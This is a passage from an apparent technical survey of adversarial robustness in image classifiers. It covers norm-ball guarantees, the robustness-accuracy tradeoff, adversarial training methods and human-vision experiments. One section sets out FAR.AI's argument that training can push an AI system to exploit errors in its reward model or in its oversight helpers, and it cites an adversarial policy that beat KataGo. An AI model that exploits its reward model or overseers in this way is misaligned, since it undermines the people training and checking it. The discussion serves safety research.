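For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the chance that a single try finds an error is less than 10⁻¹⁹² when r = 2ε. When r = 10ε, the chance is about one in 10 million, so 2,000 tries per image would find an error in at most one in 5,000 images.

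The real networks failed much more often than that, on two images in five. Their boundaries may curve towards the images, or the attack may have missed closer errors. A flat boundary would explain the result if the nearest error was half as far away as the one the attack found, because random changes from the largest ball would then cross the boundary about once in 360 tries. Large random noise is therefore a better test than the theorem implies, although it still misses most of the weaknesses that an attack finds.

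Their model also shows how a classifier can be accurate and stable under noise but still vulnerable to attack. Suppose each of two classes evenly fills a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and the centres are 0.2 apart. The balls overlap, but a flat boundary halfway between the centres mislabels at most about one point in 10 million. Nearly every point lies close to the boundary, so an attacker who can move a point by 0.2 can cause an error on all but about one in 10 million. A move drawn at random from a ball of radius 0.2 causes an error at most about twice in 100,000 tries.

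Training on noisy images does not remove a network's vulnerability to adversarial attacks. When Sutton and colleagues added large random changes to the training images, the networks remained almost as vulnerable and lost a good deal of accuracy. In PRBench, smaller noise reduced accuracy by less than one point, but the network still had no resistance to AutoAttack.

### Attackers who make large changes

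A norm-ball guarantee is not enough for security either. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* calls for a realistic attacker behind any set of attack rules. It doesn't expect researchers to know every detail of the system under attack, but it says they should provide at least a rough outline. It also recommends preferring threats that resemble real ones, while leaving room for future ones.

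The norm ball often fails this test. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can crop it, rotate it, add a border or use a different picture with the same content. A proof that no change of up to eight levels per pixel affects the label would not hinder this attacker, because these changes are usually larger than that.

The weaker requirements are adequate only against even more unusual attackers. Probabilistic robustness would be enough against an attacker who picks changes at random and has only a few tries. A learned perceptual distance suits an attacker whose changes must go unnoticed by someone who can compare the altered image with the original, but a person who looks at an uploaded photograph has usually never seen the original. Input-dependent radii suit an attacker who cannot choose which image to alter. Some real situations are close to these. For example,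 someone who alters a physical object in front of a camera has little control over the exact image that results, but is not limited to faint changes either.

The norm ball and its relaxations are similarly weak against attackers who make visible changes, and they differ mainly against those who make small ones. If a classifier fails under tiny changes, a determined attacker can easily fool it while keeping the rest of the image the same. The relaxations give up the norm ball's protection against this.

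### The worst-case argument from AI safety

In March 2023, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, made a broader case for worst-case robustness in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The paper concerns methods for making an advanced AI system behave as its designers intend, many of which use a second AI system, which FAR.AI calls a helper, to train or check the main one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, the helper is a reward model. It learns from people's judgements to predict how much they would like an answer, and the main system learns to produce answers that get high scores.

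In this arrangement, training acts as the attacker, even if no one intends it to. Training pushes the main system towards whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors. FAR.AI points out that reward models for language systems have given high scores to gibberish, so developers add a penalty that keeps the main system's answers close to those it gave before this training.

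A low average error rate may not be enough. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a top score to one random answer in a million. A system that picks the highest-scoring of ten answers will almost never pick one of these errors, but if it chooses among a million answers, there is a 63% chance that they include at least one. Reinforcement learning can find such answers faster than random sampling, because each success makes similar answers more likely.

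FAR.AI does not think every method is equally exposed. It rates the risk by how easily the main system could exploit the helper and how much its training rewards it for doing so:

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debate between systems | Medium | High | High |
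| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tools that only audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

FAR.AI says these ratings are subjective. Its best evidence that skill does not bring worst-case robustness comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an opponent against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. A later version of the opponent still won 76% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. FAR.AI had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they train against opponents that try to beat them.

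FAR.AI would consider the problem solved if nobody could, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This standard permits many small errors, such as being tricked into a slightly bad trade, but unlike a norm ball, it doesn't limit the size of the change an attacker may make. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would meet this standard before AI transforms society, 45% that they would meet it afterwards, and 35% that they never would.

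The argument is weaker if people keep correcting the reward model. When the main system finds an answer that the reward model overrates, a person can mark it as bad and the reward model can be trained on the correction. The reward model then has to be accurate only for the kinds of answers the main system currently gives, and a lack of robustness mainly means that people have to label more answers. Some training methods learn directly from people's preferences and have no separate reward model to exploit.

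Whether this is enough depends on how many corrections are needed. People can keep up if each correction teaches the reward model to recognise a whole family of bad answers, but not if nearly every bad answer needs its own, especially once the system's work is too difficult for them to judge. Adversarial training of classifiers is a discouraging precedent, since it also corrects errors as they appear and has left many in place. But the penalty for straying from earlier answers limits how far the main system can search, whereas an outsider attacking a classifier faces no such penalty.

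FAR.AI was more hopeful about fault-tolerant methods, which would work even if the helpers remain exploitable, than about making the helpers robust. These methods require a worst-case guarantee from the system as a whole rather than from each component. Limits on access, human checks and repeated correction can make up for a component that sometimes fails.

### Which uses can accept a weaker guarantee

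Probabilistic robustness suits systems whose inputs vary by chance, such as a parcel-sorting camera with sensor noise. If the classifier mislabels one noisy image in a million, a depot that handles a million parcels a day will misdirect about one a day. But an attacker who can deliberately produce that image can cause the error repeatedly.

The distribution of random changes has to resemble the real disturbances. In PRBench, the network trained on uniform noise kept the right label on 70.48% of uniform changes at a radius of 0.12, but on only 49.32% of Gaussian ones. With adversarial training, the figures were 94.85% and 91.54%, so it may be worth the lower clean accuracy when the noise distribution is unknown. Real disturbances such as fog or a dirty lens affect neighbouring pixels together, unlike any of the noise in these tests.

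A tester must also be able to check the tolerance. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million random changes to a given image cause an error, a tester needs to try about three million changes without seeing an error. That is feasible for a few important images but not for a whole test set, so claims about very rare errors usually depend on a statistical model as well as direct tests.

Input-dependent radii suit systems that can refer difficult cases to a person. A hospital could accept a classifier's label for a scan with a large certified radius and send the rest to a radiologist. The radius is the amount of measurement error the label can withstand. Patients or staff with a reason to manipulate scans could still aim for images that the classifier labels with confidence, and they might make changes larger than the certificate covers.

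Learned perceptual distances are useful for finding and repairing as many weaknesses as possible, because they include changes that pixel norms leave out. They are a poor basis for a promise to a customer or regulator, who would have to trust both the classifier and the network that measures the distance.

None of these guarantees is enough for a spam filter, a malware detector or a face-recognition lock, where people gain from causing errors and can try repeatedly. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on another. These systems need worst-case tests against the changes their attackers can make, and defences outside the classifier, such as limits on the number of attempts and a second check on the result.

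## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

A spam filter or malware detector may need worst-case robustness, but it also has to classify ordinary messages and files correctly. Adversarial training has usually made classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs. When Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 in 2017, its accuracy on unaltered images fell by about eight percentage points. Researchers still disagree about whether such losses are unavoidable.

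Early evidence suggested that robustness and accuracy conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 leading ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. But comparing existing networks can't show whether some other classifier could be both accurate and robust, so theorists studied artificial tasks for which they could work out the best possible classifier.

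### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which every very accurate classifier is easy to fool. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

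Suppose p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and d = 10,000. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean of 0.03y lies three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. To maximize clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely more on the weak features than on the strong one.

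An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.03y instead of 0.03y, and its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. The table compares classifiers that use only one kind of feature.

| Attacker's budget | Accuracy of the weak features' average | Accuracy of the strong feature |
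|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

At a budget of 0.01, the average is still the better choice under attack, so robustness is no reason to switch to the strong feature. Accuracy and robustness conflict only at larger budgets.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not avoid it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if any classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

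δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the upper bound on robust accuracy is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The bound follows from counting the inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. The attacker can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. In 95% of attacked inputs, the strong feature then indicates the right label and the weak features indicate the wrong one. Clean data contains the same disagreement in the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong, but there the weak features are right, and the classifier cannot tell the two cases apart.

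To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier can be wrong on at most 1% of clean inputs, so it can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of disagreements. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is still correct, which is 19% of all inputs. In the remaining 5%, every feature points to the wrong label. A classifier could get these right only by going against all the evidence, which would lower its clean accuracy far more than it raised its robustness.

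More data would not help, because the limit follows from the distribution itself. Even the *Bayes classifier*, which has the lowest possible error on clean inputs, is easy to fool.

Tsipras and colleagues also show that, on this task with slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d), ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of p for any budget below 1. Adversarial training works as intended here, and it trades clean accuracy for robustness.

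It is harder to establish whether photographs resemble this task. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one ignored every feature below a certain correlation. They also made an ordinary classifier robust by training it only on the more strongly correlated features. As they added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. The model predicts this pattern, although linear classifiers of handwritten digits are very different from modern networks.

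The class separation that Yang and colleagues measured on real images does not rule out such a conflict. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the artificial task, the closest two with different labels are typically more than 4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. That is more than 30 times 0.12, which is twice the perturbation budget. The sample looks well separated because 50,000 points are very sparse in 10,000 dimensions, but the two classes still overlap, and no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on this task.

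### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the name *boundary error* to the share of correctly labelled inputs that lie within ε of the decision boundary, and based a training method on the sum:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

In one example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between − and + in stripes of width ε, the perturbation budget. When ε is 0.1, there are ten stripes, and every input is within ε of an input with the other label.

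| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "+" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Suppose the stripes stay the same but the budget falls to 0.01. The classifier that follows the stripes now fails only within 0.01 of the nine places where the label changes, so its robust error is 18%. No classifier can do better, because robustly correct points on either side of a label change must be at least 0.02 apart. The same classifier now has the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy, so a distribution can limit robust accuracy without requiring any loss of clean accuracy.

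Zhang and colleagues named their method TRADES. Counting errors directly is too hard for a training procedure, so they replace the counts with smooth quantities that bound the robust error from above. In the form that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses, the loss for a labelled example (x, y) is essentially

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) )

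Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels, and the KL divergence measures how far one such list is from another. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training. When β is very large, the second term dominates, and in the striped example the best solution approaches the classifier that always answers "+".

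TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries. Its designers also reported robust accuracy of about 57% in a setting where earlier defences had reached at most 47%. But a gain in robust accuracy doesn't come with a fixed loss of clean accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports CIFAR-10 tests in which switching a ResNet-18 network from PGD training to TRADES lowered clean accuracy from 82.92% to 79.67% and raised robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.62%. On a larger network of a different design, the same switch improved both.

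The second term never uses the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* combines TRADES with *robust self-training*, in which an ordinary network first labels many extra images. The robust network then learns to predict the same labels for those images, both with and without an attack. This could reduce a loss of accuracy caused by too few examples, but not one that the data distribution makes unavoidable.

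### When the classifier is too simple

Preetum Nakkiran proposed that the conflict may come from the kind of classifier researchers use. According to *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), he constructed a task on which every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some γ above zero. If γ were 1/2, for instance, a linear classifier with a clean error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran blamed the restriction to simple classifiers and argued that robustness requires more complex ones.

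A small change to the task of Tsipras and colleagues shows how this can happen. In the changed task, two values, each +1 or −1 at random, replace the strong feature, and the label is their product. The 10,000 weak features stay the same. A linear classifier can still be right 99.87% of the time by averaging the weak features, but an attacker with a budget of 0.06 defeats it. If it relies on the two new values instead, it can get only three of their four combinations right, so its robust accuracy is at most 75%. A classifier that multiplies the two values is always right against an attacker with any budget below 1. Someone who tried only linear classifiers would therefore find a large conflict between accuracy and robustness, even though the distribution contains none.

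Nakkiran's argument does not account for the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Morris and colleagues describe the Tsipras result as one about linear classifiers, but the theorem covers every classifier, however complex. The Nakkiran and Tsipras results concern different data distributions, and whether the tradeoff applies to photographs depends on which of the two kinds of task they resemble more.

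### How far robustness moves the boundary

In October 2026, Morris and colleagues asked how much the best robust classifier differs from the Bayes classifier when complexity is unlimited. They considered two classes and assumed that the whole distribution was known. They treated each classifier as the region of inputs it labels 1. They compared the two regions within a bounded part of the space using the *Hausdorff distance*, the farthest that any point in either region lies from the other region.

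As the budget ε shrinks, this distance is at most

- C₀ · √ε if the boundary of the Bayes classifier may have corners
- C₁ · ε if that boundary is smooth

C₀ and C₁ depend on the distribution, the norm and the number of dimensions, but not on ε.

The difference arises because a robust classifier gains by shortening its boundary, which leaves fewer inputs within an attacker's reach. Suppose the boundary has a corner in two dimensions and the classifier cuts it off to a depth h. This shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to h, which reduces boundary error by about εh. The cut mislabels an area of about h². Near the Bayes boundary, the probabilities of the two classes differ by only about h, so the extra clean error is about h³. The cut is worthwhile as long as h³ is less than εh, so h can grow to about √ε. A smooth boundary has no corner to cut, and shortening it moves it by only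 about ε.

An earlier bound by two of the three researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, that factor is 0.999, so it hardly limits the distance. The new factor, √ε, is 0.18. Morris and colleagues show with examples that neither new rate can be improved in general.

The theorem still has little direct bearing on photographs. In the smooth case, with other properties of the distribution held fixed, C₁ grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so for CIFAR-10 it could easily outweigh a small ε. The theorem also requires inputs to occur everywhere in the space, with one class becoming steadily more likely than the other on each side of the boundary, but real image classes may have empty gaps between them. For a finite dataset, Morris and colleagues' result requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples,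 a number with more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10.

### Why a small shift can cause many errors

The difference in error rates between two classifiers depends on how many inputs lie between their decision boundaries, so even a tight bound on the distance between the boundaries would not determine it. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the averaging classifier answers "+1" when the average of the weak features is above zero. Lowering this threshold to −0.06 moves the boundary by 0.06 in the ℓ∞ norm. Nearly every input of class −1 has an average between −0.06 and zero, so clean accuracy falls from 99.87% to about 50%.

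A shift of the same size can also be almost harmless. If two classes follow bell curves centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is zero, with an error rate of 15.87%. Moving it to 0.06 raises the error rate by only 0.04 percentage points, because few inputs lie between the two thresholds and the classes are almost equally common there.

A large distance can also be misleading. If two classifiers disagree only in a small, remote area that contains one input in a million, their regions may be very far apart, but their error rates differ by at most one in a million.

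The theorem is compatible with the result of Tsipras and colleagues. Morris and colleagues fix a well-behaved distribution and let the budget shrink towards zero, where the difference between the two classifiers disappears, whereas Tsipras and colleagues fix a budget that is large compared with the means of the weak features. Their task also becomes easy when the budget is small enough, as the 97.7% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 shows. Only experiments can show whether 8/255 counts as a small budget for photographs.

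### Current scores

The theoretical results suggest four possible reasons why a robust network may be less accurate than an ordinary one:

| Cause of the lost accuracy | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution | Weak features that an attacker can reverse | Only a smaller budget |
| Too simple a classifier | A linear classifier that cannot multiply two values | A more flexible classifier |
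| Too little data | A robust pattern that the training set is too small to reveal | More examples |
| The training method | A penalty on changes that need no penalty | A better training objective |

All four lower the same two scores, so researchers have to vary one thing at a time to tell them apart. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) directly compares ordinary and adversarial training, using ViT-B, an 85-million-parameter network pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares the paper's CIFAR-10 results with those of the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which ranked first on the April 2026 copy of RobustBench. All results use a budget of 8/255.

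| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Ordinary | 96.26% | 0% |
| ViT-B | Adversarial (PGD) | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| ViT-B | TRADES | 86.24% | 41.38% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Adversarial | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training lowered ViT-B's clean accuracy by 11 points. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues is less than three points below the ordinary ViT-B in clean accuracy and far more robust than the other two robust networks. Its gap to the best ordinary classifiers is larger, because some are more accurate than this ViT-B.

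Clean and robust accuracy have both risen since 2017. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues has over six points more clean accuracy and almost 28 points more robust accuracy than the one by Mądry and colleagues, even though it faced a stronger attack. The early losses therefore cannot have been entirely due to the data distribution.

Adversarial training still greatly reduces clean accuracy on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it lowered ViT-B's clean accuracy from 86.10% to 64.14%, and robust accuracy reached 22.58%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, clean accuracy fell from 80.94% to 58.82%, and robust accuracy reached only 14.92%.

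Network size alone does not explain the losses on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.4 points for ViT-S and 11.2 points for ViT-B, which has four times as many parameters. If simplicity were the only problem, the loss should shrink steadily as networks grow. Larger networks can still improve both clean and robust accuracy. In *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replacing a ResNet-18 with a much wider network raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 87.49% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 50.96%.

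The amount of training data also has a mixed effect. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on small subsets of a dataset, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because the altered images served as extra examples. With larger training sets, ordinary training gave higher clean accuracy. This fits their theory, since only a well-trained ordinary network can make full use of weak features. But they tested nothing larger than the standard datasets, and robust learning may need far more examples than those contain.

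### Accuracy lost for almost no robustness

Some of the lost accuracy clearly comes from how networks are trained. ReBAT is an adversarial training method published in 2023. Its designers suggested using a stronger attacker in the later part of training, with a budget of 10/255 instead of 8/255, and Wang and Liu tested this suggestion. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for two methods, including RPAT++, Wang and Liu's own extension of ReBAT.

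| Method | Later training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 8/255 | 82.09% | 55.77% | 50.72% |
| ReBAT | 10/255 | 77.57% | 56.79% | 50.91% |
| RPAT++ | 8/255 | 82.63% | 56.27% | 51.00% |
| RPAT++ | 10/255 | 79.25% | 57.04% | 51.25% |

Training ReBAT with the larger budget, 10/255, lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 points. The distribution can't be responsible for that loss, because the same kind of network trained with the smaller budget avoids it and is almost exactly as robust. The network trained at 10/255 may be better at withstanding changes of that size, which these scores do not measure. But for a system that has to withstand changes of 8/255, the larger budget brought almost no benefit.

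The choice of loss can have a similar effect. When Wang, Ding and Wang trained ViT-B with MART, a method that gives extra weight to misclassified images, robust accuracy was 44.73%, more than three points higher than with TRADES, but clean accuracy was 75.91%, more than ten points lower. Unlike the change of budget, switching to MART made the network more robust, but the accompanying loss of clean accuracy was far larger than the leading network's. A large loss of clean accuracy for a small gain in robustness between two methods is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy the best possible classifier would have to lose.

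### Methods that aim to reduce the cost

Researchers have tried several ways to recover the lost accuracy without giving up robustness. Wang and Liu found that attacks change an adversarially trained network's output less on the images that still fool it than on the images it classifies correctly under attack. They conclude that training has already put too much pressure on the network to ignore changes to the difficult images, and that the problem is where the decision boundary lies.

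Their method, RPAT, trains the network so that its output can change, but steadily. An image halfway between the original and the attacked version should produce an output halfway between the outputs for those two images. But the observation has another possible explanation. The failures they counted include images that the network already got wrong before the attack, and an attack may barely need to change the output to keep those answers wrong.

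Wang, Ye and colleagues studied images that the network labels correctly but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a change of less than 0.8/255 can change the label. Weakening the training attacks on these images improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. This suggests that full-sized training attacks are wasted on images where the network cannot withstand them anyway. Their method, RAAT, uses smaller changes for such images and also trains the network to give consistent answers on blends of two attacked versions of the same image.

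*Sparse Fine-Tuning* found that during adversarial training of ViT-B, 5% of the parameters received 67.7% of the total training signal. It proposes SAFT, a method that updates only the parameters with the strongest signal, which make up 3.6% of the parameters in ViT-B.

The table gives each method's CIFAR-10 scores beside those of the training method it modifies. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

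| Method | Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPAT, added to PGD training | ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.20% | 46.74% → 48.00% |
| RAAT, added to PGD training | ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| RAAT, added to ReBAT | PreActResNet-18 | 82.09% → 82.76% | 50.72% → 51.65% |
| SAFT, added to PGD training | ViT-B | 85.04% → 82.55% | 41.16% → 41.61% |
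| SAFT, added to TRADES | ViT-B | 86.24% → 87.00% | 41.38% → 41.04% |

RPAT and RAAT improve both scores, so the standard methods had not reached the best balance even for these small networks. But the gains are around one point or less, and scores for the same method vary between runs by a few tenths of a point. RPAT's advantage over ReBAT is even smaller. Wang and Liu reported gains of 0.54 points in clean accuracy and 0.28 in robust accuracy, but *Robust Alignment*, a later paper with two of the same authors, reported gains of 0.18 and 0.03.

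SAFT mainly saves memory. It lowers clean accuracy with PGD training, while with TRADES it slightly raises accuracy and slightly lowers robustness. Its designers acknowledge that the trade-off "is not eliminated".

The training examples may be part of the problem. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tracked the 10,000 hardest images in CIFAR-10's training set, those that networks were slowest to learn. Late in adversarial training, the network began to classify more of these images correctly under attack, and at the same time its robust accuracy on test images began to fall quickly. Its results on the 10,000 easiest training images did not change, so the decline probably came from memorising the hard ones.

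Many hard images are unusual members of their class or have the wrong label. A network that bends its decision boundary around a mislabelled cat loses robustness because of the labelling error, not because of how real cats and dogs are distributed. Removing hard images late in training improved results on test images for both ordinary and adversarial training, with a larger improvement for adversarial training. Lee and colleagues prefer to keep these images but train the network to be less confident on them, in proportion to their difficulty.

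### How much of the loss could be inherent

The network by Bartoldson and colleagues scores 73.71% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, with clean accuracy of about 93.7%. Since clean accuracy can't exceed 100%, achieving that robust score requires giving up at most 6.3 points of clean accuracy. The true minimum may be much lower. The 6.3-point bound applies only at that level of robustness, and a stronger attack could lower the robust score.

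The same two numbers limit how severe a conflict of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe could be. If CIFAR-10 had the structure of their task, a classifier could reach 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy only if p were at least 0.92. A classifier that used only the robust features would then be right at least 92% of the time, so it would lose at most eight points of clean accuracy. This is only a rough guide, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and a far more complicated structure, but it suggests that robust networks with clean accuracies in the low 80s are mostly limited by their data and training.

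A conflict in the distribution could matter more at higher levels of robustness. If researchers kept adding data and computation and the clean accuracy of robust networks levelled off below that of ordinary ones, this would be evidence that robustness inherently reduces accuracy, while a gap that kept shrinking would be evidence against it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 no longer fit their original label. A network can gain robust accuracy by making invariance errors on these images, which complicates the test. Its clean accuracy need not fall, because the altered images are not in the test set, but it would mislabel any real photographs that resemble them.

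## Whether people are robust to small changes

GoogLeNet classified the altered image of a panda as a gibbon, but people still see a panda. Many researchers take this as proof that robust classification is possible, since human vision seems to manage it. But others point out that people find meaning in some very small changes, so a classifier that ignored every small change would sometimes be wrong.

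### Two arguments from human vision

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that conclusive evidence that the brain resists some kind of adversarial example would show that a robust mechanism exists, just as the brain showed that object recognition was possible before any program could do it. If the brain is vulnerable too, they suggest, researchers should perhaps concentrate on systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are easy to fool.

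Conclusive evidence about human robustness is hard to get. An attacker who knows a network's weights can compute which change to each pixel will do the most damage, but nobody can do this for a brain. Researchers instead make images that fool networks and test whether the same images affect people. A network can look robust under indirect tests of this kind and then fail completely against an attack designed for it, as networks trained with defensive distillation did. People's success on such images is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a network's good score under AutoAttack.

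Dai and Gifford make the second argument. Their theorem on small changes covers any rule for labelling images, so they describe one that includes a person. The person sits in a room with a monitor and a list of labels, and gives each image one label or none. A computer stores every answer and repeats it if the same image returns, so the arrangement is a classifier even if the person is inconsistent. Nearly all possible images look like static, so it is reasonable to suppose that at least half of them get no label. The theorem then applies to the labelled images as a group, and it implies that a small change is enough to turn most of them into images that the person would not label.

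Dai and Gifford connect this result to line drawings. Drawing a parachute over a photograph, or even over static, changes only a small share of the pixels, but people see a parachute. For 224 × 224 images, the theorem implies that changing 338 pixels is enough to change the class of all but 2.2% of the images in a class. That is about enough pixels to draw a thin circle 107 pixels across. They conclude that a vision system that agrees with people should not be robust to every small change, because people are not.

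The argument works best when the size of a change is measured by counting pixels. If the circle is white on black, its ℓ∞ norm is 1, the largest possible, and its ℓ2 norm is about 32, more than five times the ℓ2 change of 6.0 that the theorem requires. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that line drawings can be large in the ℓ2 norm. The theorem also weights all possible images equally, so it does not show that small changes make people mislabel photographs.

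However, the change from one faint drawing to another can fit inside the usual ℓ∞ ball. For example, a 3 could be drawn on a mid-grey background in lines only four brightness levels lighter than the grey, which is just visible on a good screen. Redrawing it as a 5 changes no pixel by more than four levels, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People would correctly read the first drawing as a 3 and the second as a 5. Few photographs have so little contrast, so experiments on ordinary pictures matter more.

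### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people on photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each photograph so that networks would assign it to the other class in its pair. They changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. To make the changes more likely to affect people, they attacked ten networks at once and added a layer that imitates the blur in human peripheral vision. Each picture stayed on the screen for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

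Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested the same noise turned upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but made the attack ineffective. The upside-down noise changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

People were also less accurate when the attack's noise was the right way up than when it was upside down. Most participants judged more than one pair of classes, which gave 91 comparisons, and accuracy was lower with the upright noise in 61 of them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) probably reports the same data, since the design and group sizes match. It puts the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points.

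In another test, neither button was correct. For example, an aeroplane might appear in a session on cats and dogs after an attack had pushed it towards "dog" with changes of up to 40 levels. For all three pairs, people chose the attacker's class more than half the time, so the noise influenced which wrong answer they gave as well as hiding the object.

With unlimited time, these images generally did not fool people. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this with 50 people, who sorted cats from dogs at their own pace. They misclassified 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of images with flipped noise. Noise that covered important details may explain some of the difference.

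Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why extra time helps. The brain has many feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack, and these may make people robust when they are not rushed. Alternatively, people may still be vulnerable with extra time, but attacks designed on networks without feedback may not exploit their weaknesses. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, and only the first supports the claim that human vision proves robustness is possible.

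### Slight biases without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then studied smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels, with no time limit. People shown a clear picture of a cat will answer "cat" whatever faint noise it contains, so the researchers asked them to compare images instead. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

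In one of these experiments, the photograph belonged to neither of the classes people were asked about. It might show an omelette, with one version pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People's choices depended on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so they were not simply choosing the more distorted picture.

When the changes were limited to two levels, people's choices matched the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People would reach 52% if they noticed a useful difference in four of every 100 pairs and guessed on the other 96. A network that had not been used to make the images matched the attack 85.3% of the time. People matched the attack more often as the changes grew, averaging about six percentage points above chance across the four sizes.

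People can show this bias without changing the label they give an image. Someone can find one omelette slightly more cat-like than another and still call both omelettes. When people classified single altered images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. Robust accuracy depends only on the label, so these experiments do not show that people fail the norm-ball test, but they do show that the changes are not meaningless noise to people. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

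Self-attention models compare all parts of an image with each other, while convolutional networks apply small filters across it. When people directly compared images altered using each type of network, they more often chose those made with self-attention models as closer to the attacker's class. The self-attention models' changes followed the edges of objects more closely, which may explain the preference.

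### Guessing the machine's answer

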